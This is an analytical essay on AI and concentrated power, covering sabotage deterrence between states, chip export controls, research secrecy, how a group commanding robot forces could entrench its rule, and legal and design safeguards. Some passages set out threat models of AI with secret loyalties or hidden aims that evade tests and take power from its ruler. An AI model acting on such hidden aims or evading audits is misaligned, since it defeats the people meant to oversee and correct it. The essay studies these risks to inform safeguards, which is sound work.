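Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM depends on wrecking a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it therefore doesn't require a state to survive a first strike or to prove who attacked it. They expect states to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone recommends it. To make this less chaotic, they propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, discuss which activities they won't tolerate, avoid fortifying their data centres, and eventually let in inspectors.

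#### Red lines and visibility

For deterrence to work, a state has to know roughly what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks names fully automated AI research as an example. The MIRI essay objects that companies automate research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross that line. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after the main training run. Once AI systems are doing all the research, other states might have very little time left to intervene.

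Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when the threshold for a response is somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They also say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals enough time to act. The grid example is not very strong, because an attack on a grid is a single event that everyone would notice.

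Foreign governments would struggle to see what was happening inside a laboratory. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. Some senior American officials refused to believe it even with that evidence, and superintelligence would leave no similar physical trace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper admits.

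In the original plan, the threat of sabotage pushes states to accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that lax security at most laboratories lets foreign spies learn a good deal. A small group with exclusive access would probably tighten security early, so its rivals would know less and might attack sooner.

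#### Delay, dispersal and escalation

The nuclear cases support another of the critics' objections, that sabotage usually delays a programme without ending it. The MIRI essay reports that in the war games its author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly. This evidence is limited, but it fits what happened in Iran.

The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a state from racing. In an invented example, a state values winning the race at 100 and would lose 20 if saboteurs wrecked its project. It is better off racing unless sabotage has more than an 83% chance of success (100 ÷ 120). If its rivals also threaten its cities and industry, raising its loss to 300, any chance above 25% is enough to deter it (100 ÷ 400). Rivals who can't be sure of stopping the project therefore have a reason to threaten much more than the project,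 and a dispute over a data centre could turn into a general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would slow that state down, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. They doubt that anyone could easily put a modern data centre underground, because of its size and heat. Delaney lists buried data centres and training spread over many sites as ways the United States might carry on, but agrees that they would take time and money. These obstacles favour the attacker in the short run, but over several years a rich state could probably protect part of its computing. The attacks of 2026 have given rich states a reason to start.

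Both supporters and critics of sabotage worry about escalation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance fits that description better. In October 2026 Ukraine and Russia were retaliating against each other for attacks on data centres by attacking more of them, and neither had used nuclear weapons. But they had already been at war for more than four years, whereas China would be starting a war if it bombed a data centre in Virginia.

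To protect a MAIM arrangement, Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The MIRI essay proposes a bigger change, in which states would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at large concentrations of them, both of which outsiders can observe. That would be easier to enforce, but states would give up much of the benefit of more advanced AI.

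Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about 25%. The estimates are personal judgements, and he assumes an American government that still answers to voters who don't want a world war.

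After a coup, that assumption would fail. China would probably fear the new rulers more, and they might be less willing to back down. Replacing Delaney's figures with 90%, 80% and 30% gives a result of about 22%, nearly the same as before, but China now attacks in 72% of cases and the rulers refuse to give way in most of them.

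## Suppressing research through secrecy and export rules

Governments can hold back AI research without attacking anyone. They can require licences for chip exports, refuse visas, classify papers or stop engineers from travelling, and an elected government can do all of this as easily as one that came to power in a coup. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) predict that autonomous weapons will make such restrictions more common. It is a position paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and reports no experiments.

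Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that once an army has replaced many of its soldiers with machines, better machine-learning software makes it stronger. Research on robots or image recognition then becomes a defence matter, even if the researchers intended it for warehouses. A government that is ahead will want to keep its chips, data and experts away from its rivals. The researchers expect censorship of civilian research, monitoring of scientists and less international collaboration. None of this requires superhuman AI. In 2024 they judged that no country's defence yet depended on autonomous weapons, and thought this could change within five to ten years.

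They also call limits on AI hardware and software "futile" as a way to stop autonomous weapons from spreading, because the software is freely available and a weapon needs only a small, ordinary chip. The V-Bat, a drone made by the American company Shield AI, uses an Nvidia module that performs 100 trillion operations per second. They put the US export limit at 48 times that, which overstates the gap. The limit of 4,800 is a score that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. With eight-bit operations, the module scores about 800, a sixth of the limit, which is still low enough to support their point. Despite heavy sanctions, Russia's Lancet drone also uses an Nvidia module to track targets.

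### Chip rules since 2022

In slides for the conference, Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted that visa limits and chip controls would tighten and that more countries would merge military and civilian research. They also listed publication limits and security clearances for civilian AI work, but with question marks. A year later, in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) added that controls on software and algorithms would probably follow those on hardware.

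The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so the existence of chip controls doesn't confirm the prediction, but the official reasons for them fit it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, feared that foreign armed forces would use AI to make faster decisions and improve their autonomous systems, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It also feared that they would use AI to spy on citizens.

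Export rules have both tightened and loosened since 2024. The 2025 framework known as the AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

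That November the White House blocked the B30A, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, as The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports. A month later President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's previous generation, with a 25% duty going to the US government. Officials had apparently concluded that a complete ban was pushing China to build its own chips faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. Exporters must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips and that China will receive no more than half as many chips as the United States.

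In November 2026 the administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to American chips, which they had been renting in data centres outside China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The new rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries more than 12 million points of processing power. That equals about 750 H100s, which score about 16,000 points each. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which smugglers might pass them on.

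The new rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it backed a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

Smugglers have also evaded the controls. *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* ("New US restrictions on exports of AI chips"), from wallstreet-online, describes one case in which US prosecutors say smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies.

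Trade has shaped these rules at least as much as fear of robot armies. In late 2025 the United States suspended another control, on companies owned by blacklisted firms, for a year. In exchange, China suspended limits on its rare earth exports, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). A government determined to stop Chinese AI regardless of the consequences would probably not have made that deal or allowed H200 sales to China.

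### Researchers, papers and laboratories

The forecast about researchers has been more accurate, mostly because of China. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, describes a new requirement that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get official approval before going abroad. By September, some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many people the curbs affect.

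Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let officials bar people from leaving China if they might endanger its industrial or technological security. China had also ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. These measures closely resemble what Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted, but the apparent motive is to stop American companies from getting Chinese technology and staff. Neither Bloomberg report connects the measures with autonomous weapons.

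The United States has tended to keep researchers out rather than keep them in. By 2024 it had refused visas to some Chinese scientists. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider this cruel and possibly self-defeating. They give the example of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who went on to lead China's rocket programme after the United States deported him in the 1950s.

Governments show much less sign of censoring ordinary AI papers. US export rules generally do not cover published research. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a control on software, because it would have restricted exports of some closed models' trained parameters. But it exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and the government never enforced it. Some companies now publish less about their best models, but they have commercial reasons for this.

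Militaries are demanding more from civilian laboratories, though the demands vary a great deal by country. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" draws universities into weapons work, and by 2021 an estimated 48 of them were helping to develop uncrewed undersea vehicles. The US government mostly offers contracts. Google dropped a Pentagon drone project in 2018 after its employees protested, while OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses in early 2024. The Department of War has since increased the pressure by demanding "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic was still able to refuse.

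### Nuclear secrets and encryption

Earlier attempts to control dangerous knowledge help show which restrictions might last. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, almost any information about designing atomic weapons or making their fuel was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could be executed. The law also denied this information to Britain, America's wartime partner, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union did.

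Secrecy can alert rivals to the research it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were probably building a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. If the leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, rival governments could draw a similar conclusion.

Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The difficulty of getting fissile material, along with treaties and alliances, probably explains more of this than secrecy does. In an American experiment in the 1960s, three physicists with no experience of weapons work designed a credible bomb from unclassified sources. To build it, they would have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive plants can make.

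Encryption needs no rare material, but in the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying possible values on computers he had access to. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use domestically were far too long for anyone to break this way.

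US export controls on encryption failed because the methods were public and ran on any personal computer. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. MIT Press later printed its source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. Foreign companies could sell products that American ones couldn't, and the growth of online shopping gave businesses everywhere a reason to want strong encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

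AI resembles both uranium and encryption software such as PGP. A frontier AI project needs large numbers of chips from a few factories, so governments can control chips somewhat as they control uranium. A published method or a downloaded model spreads like PGP. The software in an armed drone is closer to encryption, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues are probably right that export rules can't keep it from a determined army. But this gives much less reason to think that controls on the largest data centres would fail.

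### Why a fixed compute limit decays

The AI Diffusion Rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). If a government went further and banned all training above 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Davidson and colleagues cite, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after four years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would take about 7.7 × 10²².

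The last column of the table shows how long the training would take on 750 H100s, the number that triggers the new American rule on remote access. The calculation uses, as before, 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and 40% utilization. At the start, the training would take more than five years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Needed after four years (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
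| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 24 days |
| Sixfold | 7.7 × 10²² | 36 hours |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²² | 5 hours |

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would make the training about 230 times cheaper after four years. A run that cost $100 million would then cost about $430,000, which many universities could afford.

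Nobody knows the rate of improvement very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

The ban might also affect the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, a ban that kept training runs small could slow the improvements that undermine it. AI systems that did AI research could speed up those improvements and make the limit useless much sooner.

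A government could respond by lowering the limit every year. After four years at the threefold rate, it would have to find training runs 81 times smaller than at the start. Inspectors would have to watch far more buildings, and many ordinary businesses would need permission for their work.

A fixed limit on training compute works better for a government that only wants to stay ahead. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a government exempted its own project and that growth continued, the project could use about 625 times the legal limit after four years (5⁴). Everyone else would have models as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent, but the exempt project would have much better ones.

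### The case for controls

Supporters of controls can also cite reasons other than military rivalry. BIS warned in 2025 that advanced AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. Even a two- or three-year delay would give others time to prepare defences. If the country targeted by the controls is planning an invasion, its neighbours might value a delay in its weapons programme more than open science.

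Export controls can cause delay even when some chips get through. Chinese companies rent chips abroad and buy them from smugglers, which suggests they can't get enough legally at home. Sanctions also make it hard for Russia to replace any Nvidia chips it lost in the attacks on Yandex. But delay gives the target country a reason to build its own industry. Chinese chipmakers now hold 41% of their domestic market for AI chips, according to figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. It's hard to say how much of that share is due to the controls, because China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

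Simmons-Edler and colleagues would limit secrecy to specialized military data, such as recordings of real targets, and the models trained on it. A military can keep these secret without restricting civilian researchers who work on robot navigation. This seems sensible for weapons, but it wouldn't address the danger of a general-purpose model that can help someone design a virus.

They also concede that an aggressive state might one day build autonomous weapons that only other autonomous weapons could counter, and that other countries might then need their own as a deterrent. A government that needed such a deterrent would have a good reason to protect its research.

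### Secrecy without a plot

None of these rules is evidence that somebody is planning to seize power. Elected governments have controlled weapons technology for generations. The American rule on remote access was published with a 60-day comment period, and two departments of the same government quarrelled openly about chip controls before it appeared. A group planning a coup would welcome rules that let fewer outsiders examine its AI, but an honest official who feared foreign spies might ask for the same rules.

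Ordinary governments have used even extreme secrecy. American officials kept the details of the atomic bomb from Harry Truman while he was vice-president. They told him only after he became president in April 1945, and then gave him control of the weapon.

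## How the group could keep power, and how its rule could fail

Truman left office in January 1953 and handed control of the atomic bomb to his elected successor. A group that had taken power illegally would want to avoid such a handover, but holding a country requires different resources from seizing it. In March 1920 rebel soldiers marched into Berlin, the elected government fled, and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

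Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the winners hold power for seven days, so their figures are of little use for judging how long the winners last. Svolik, whose data are more useful here, counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| What removed the ruler | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of his own government or army | 205 | 68% |
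| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The table leaves out rulers who died naturally or left office under their own rules. Even so, it gives a ruler more reason to fear his generals and ministers than to fear crowds.

### Soldiers, informers, taxes and officials

Robots would help most directly with repression. Soldiers who fire on a crowd once may not be willing to do it every week for a year, especially in their own towns, while a robot could continue as long as somebody maintained it. But today's robots can't search homes or make arrests. Until they can, the group would need human police for everyday control, or would have to enforce curfews by killing people who broke them.

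The group would also want to find opponents before they could organise. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 residents. At that ratio, a group ruling the United States would need more than five million staff and informers. The East German regime collapsed that year even though the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition.

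Software could do much of this work cheaply. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, so 340 million people would produce about 5.4 trillion. Assuming software could read a million words for 10 cents, reading everything would cost about $540,000 a day, or $200 million a year. Microphones and transcription would cost extra.

False alarms would be a bigger problem than the price. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of about 340 million are planning an uprising, and the software flags 90% of them and one in every 1,000 other people. It would flag 9,000 plotters and about 340,000 innocent people. A government with independent courts could do little with such a list, but a group that didn't care about innocent people could detain everyone on it.

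The group's source of income would also affect its hold on power. Rulers with oil already depend less on taxpayers than most governments do, but they still need oil workers. In the autumn of 1978, strikers in Iran cut oil production from about six million barrels a day to less than two million, and the shah left the country in January 1979. Davidson and colleagues think AI workers could make strikes ineffective. Machines would first have to replace electricians and dockers as well as office staff, because a strike at the power stations would also shut down the AI.

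Finally, Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could eventually let a coup leader do without even his closest allies, the group responsible for two thirds of the falls in Svolik's data. The ruler would be in most danger during the changeover. An interior minister who had watched robots replace the army could guess that his own job was next, and would have good reason to act against the ruler while he still commanded people.

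### The argument that rule could become permanent

Lock-in means that a ruler, institution or set of values has become very hard to displace. Human rulers rarely achieve it for long, partly because they die and their successors want something else. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his heir in 1969 and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

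Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence could solve Franco's problem. A ruler could first store a detailed description of his aims digitally, perhaps including an AI model of himself that could answer questions he had never considered. He could then build AI systems to pursue those aims, compare them regularly with the stored originals, and replace any that had changed. Finally, he could give these systems enough power to defeat anyone who tried to interfere. Davidson and colleagues rely on this work when they say that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely.

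The first step is the easiest to believe, because computers can repair their own records. Suppose someone keeps five copies of a file, each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a program resets every bit to the value found in most copies. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least three copies, which has a chance of about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷, per year. A file of a trillion bits would then have about one lasting error every 100,000 years.

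The other two steps depend on much stronger conditions. Someone has to build AGI and reliably give it the intended aims, which nobody knows how to do. No outside power can be strong enough to overthrow the resulting institution. Finnveden and his co-authors say that such an institution could last for millions of years, but only if most of the world's economic and military power supported it at the start.

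A perfect record also doesn't show how to interpret the ruler's wishes in circumstances he never imagined. His successors could ask the AI model of him, but after his death nobody could check whether it answered as he would have.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰). For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to stay below one in a million. But a dictatorship that lasted only 200 years would still be a disaster for the people living under it.

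### Facial recognition and unrest in China

No ruler has AGI, but the Chinese police have used facial recognition for years. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether it reduces unrest. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases of facial-recognition systems, which they identified among nearly three million government contracts. Police bought more of these systems in the three months after unrest in their area.

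Police buy these systems where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to measure whether the systems work. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which police can't control. Rain and thunder affect whether people protest on a particular day, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers checked whether the same weather was followed by less unrest in places whose police already owned more AI.

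An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone didn't reduce later unrest, and AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers over the following year, and more of their recruits worked at desks.

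In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Although the weather was close to random, police forces that bought more AI may have differed in other ways, because the purchases weren't random. The researchers did test several alternative explanations. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

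They also found that firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, and were three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler who spends money on repression may therefore get better tools for it later.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times and found that it led to more arrests of activists and fewer public services. He argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to win the goodwill of the whole population. Anita Gohdes similarly found that government killings in Syria were more likely to target specific individuals in areas with better internet access.

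Large protests can still happen. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras. The police reportedly used phone data to track some of them down, but the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

### When soldiers refuse to shoot

For most of the past century, unarmed movements have succeeded against governments more often than armed ones. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. When the government cracked down, nonviolent campaigns were six times as likely as violent ones to succeed.

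Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, used data up to 2019 and counted a campaign as successful if it overthrew the government or won independence within a year of its peak. Over the whole period, 51% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but since 2010 less than 34% have, compared with 8% of violent ones. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010, though this is a narrower group than Chenoweth's.

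Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and organisers came to rely more on demonstrations than on strikes. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth considers this a weaker explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate, since fear of being identified could be one reason the crowds got smaller.

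Larger movements have more chances to persuade soldiers, officials and business leaders to change sides. Nepstad (2012) cites a finding by Stephan and Chenoweth that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. That number probably refers to odds, because a 46-fold difference in probability would mean that campaigns without defections almost never succeeded. If so, a campaign with a 10% chance of success without defections (odds of 1 to 9) would have an 84% chance with them (odds of 46 to 9).

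Defections may not cause all of this difference. Soldiers also change sides because a movement is already winning, as Singh's theory of coups would predict.

Soldiers and police often shoot at protesters. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Governments carried out mass killings against far fewer campaigns, 23% between 1955 and 2013. The outcome seems to depend on whether enough soldiers keep shooting for long enough.

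In May 1989, crowds in Beijing blocked the first troops sent to enforce martial law, and the troops withdrew. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused a spoken order to lead his soldiers into the city, and a military court later sent him to prison. But other commanders obeyed, and on the night of 3–4 June units from several regions shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

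In Tunisia the police killed many protesters in December 2010 and January 2011, but the uprising spread and President Ben Ali fled on 14 January. Many accounts credit the head of the army, General Rachid Ammar, with refusing an order to shoot, though it is disputed whether he ever received one. The Egyptian army announced on 31 January 2011 that it would not use force against protesters, and President Mubarak resigned eleven days later. The army may have held back because Egypt depended on foreign aid and its officers knew the US government was watching, a possibility Chenoweth discusses. Scruples alone can't explain the restraint, because in August 2013, after the army had taken power, security forces killed at least 800 people in one day at a protest camp in Cairo.

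The security forces that crushed a nonviolent movement in Bahrain in 2011 may be the closest human equivalent to a robot force. The monarchy's police and soldiers included many foreign recruits, and troops from Saudi Arabia backed them. Most of these men had no family or neighbours among the protesters.

None of these campaigns faced a robot army, so the figures can't show how a campaign against one would fare. In the example above, the protesters' chance would stay at 10% if the ruler's forces couldn't defect. The real chance would be higher if strikes or hostile officials could still bring him down, and lower if fear of the robots kept people from starting a campaign at all.

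### How the group's rule could break

The group could quarrel over who commands the robots. If it had five members and the robots obeyed a majority of those still in the group, three members could remove the other two, and then two could remove the third. If the robots obeyed only unanimous orders, a majority could not purge the others this way, but one member's refusal or death could leave the group unable to command the army. Giving one person sole command would avoid both problems, but the others would have to trust that person completely.

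The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office after 1946 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. But most of these regimes had a ruling party, family or officer corps that stood to lose a lot if the regime collapsed. A ruler who had replaced his allies with AI would have no such group to take over. He might have to leave power to the machines, as Finnveden and his co-authors imagine, or choose an heir who could give them new orders.

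As long as people had to maintain the machines, technicians could sabotage them. If a robot army needed 100,000 technicians and one in 1,000 was willing to take the risk, the opposition would have 100 people with access to batteries, sensors or software updates. Surveillance would catch some of them. The ruler could automate the maintenance, but he would first need engineers to build that system.

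Opponents could get cheap drones of their own. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups attacked its outposts with home-made and modified commercial drones, and captured many of the outposts in late 2023. The army then bought more drones and jammers and won back some ground. Syrian rebels also used home-made drones in the offensive that ended Bashar al-Assad's rule in December 2024, thirteen years after he turned his army on peaceful protesters. But he fell within two weeks mainly because his soldiers stopped fighting, and a robot army might not have stopped.

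Foreign armies removed only 16 of the 303 rulers in Svolik's data, and foreign governments would probably be even more reluctant to invade a country with nuclear weapons. They could still arm the opposition, cut off trade, or offer technicians and officials a safe place to live.

The ruler's AI might also turn out not to share his aims, and it could then take power from him. Each step that protected him from disloyal people would increase this danger by leaving fewer people to notice that something was wrong and fewer forces outside the AI's control. If each new version of the AI had a 1% chance of having hidden aims that the ruler's tests missed, the chance of at least one such failure in 50 versions would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An AI that took power might treat the ruler's opponents no better than he had.

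### What a halt abroad would change

Stopping AI development in other countries would mainly protect the group from foreign rivals. Without a halt, another state could eventually build AI as good as the group's, design weapons that match the group's robots, and help the group's opponents hack those robots or hide from surveillance. The argument that the group could rule permanently depends on no outsider being able to do these things.

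The halt would have to be nearly complete, because one hidden AI project could be enough to restore the threat, and finding every project would be very difficult. If the chance of a hidden project catching up with the group were 2% each year, it would be 64% over 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Open-weight models that people had already downloaded could help opponents inside the country sooner, for instance by steering drones or finding flaws in the robots' software.

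Halting AI research elsewhere would not protect the group from internal quarrels, succession problems or sabotage at home. The group could also face a difficult choice about its own research. If it kept improving its AI to stay ahead of hidden projects, it would risk losing control of each new version, but if it stopped, one of those projects could catch up.

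## Safeguards in law, procurement and AI design

Keeping a small group from getting sole control of a robot army would be much easier than overthrowing the group afterwards. Davidson and colleagues propose measures for AI companies and governments. Human armies can act only if many people cooperate, and most of these measures would restore that unplanned check. But Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. A safeguard therefore helps most if removing it takes a long time or alarms people who can still respond.

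The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Who could remove it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how many systems one person may command | Open orders from a president or general | The defence minister if it is a policy, the legislature if it is a law | Days for a policy, months for a law |
| Several independent suppliers | Secret loyalties, or one hack that captures everything | Procurement officials and their superiors | Hours to ban a supplier, years to replace its robots |
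| Audits for secret loyalties | A hidden plot inside an AI company | The company, unless a law requires audits | By the next model |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Open orders from the top | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model | Days to months |
| Protection of models from senior executives | Secret loyalties and private use of the best AI | The chief executive or the board | Days |
| Shared access for legislatures and courts | Exclusive access | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes |

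### How each safeguard could fail

Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If 10,000 drones are enough to threaten a parliament, an army with ten million would need more than 1,000 commanders to keep each of them below that number. Those commanders would all still answer to the same president, so the limit would have to apply to him too, perhaps by making the robots wait for a second approval, from someone he can't dismiss, before any large operation at home. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, because the president alone can order the launch of an American missile, even though at least two officers have to act together to carry it out.

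Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that all of an army's robots are disloyal, but more likely that some are. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of building a secret loyalty into its robots. With one supplier, there is a 5% risk that all the robots are disloyal. With three, that risk falls to about 0.01% (0.05³), but the risk that at least one supplier's robots are disloyal rises to 14% (1 − 0.95³). A third of the army could be enough for a coup if the rest stood still, so the loyal robots would need instructions to resist. The suppliers would also have to use different underlying models, or one company could compromise them all.

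Audits depend on access to a model's internal workings and training data, as the hidden-objective experiment suggested. A company that grants this access voluntarily can withdraw it. A law requiring access would take that choice away from executives, but officials who were themselves plotting to seize power might not enforce it.

AI companies mostly guard their models against outsiders, but Davidson and colleagues want security that also holds against senior executives. For instance, a company could require two departments to approve every change to a model and make its training records impossible to delete. However, the chief executive can usually dismiss the people who enforce such rules, and a board may not be able to prevent this. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal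 power, but the company couldn't work without its employees. If AI did the research instead of employees, whoever controlled the AI would have the stronger position.

Legislatures and courts could use the best AI to check how a president was using AI, but they would need access he couldn't cut off. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, announced an agreement to supply Anthropic's model Claude to all three branches. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The same day, the GSA announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A legislature that wants AI to help it supervise the president should probably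 buy its own and run it on its own machines.

Davidson and colleagues have some answers to the problem that leaders could remove safeguards. One person acting alone can't remove government oversight of a company, or terms of service that the software enforces. Some leaders might also never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. And even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards now, while nobody knows who would win. This last argument is weaker for a president who already commands the army, because he can be fairly confident that he would win.

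### Should a robot refuse an illegal order?

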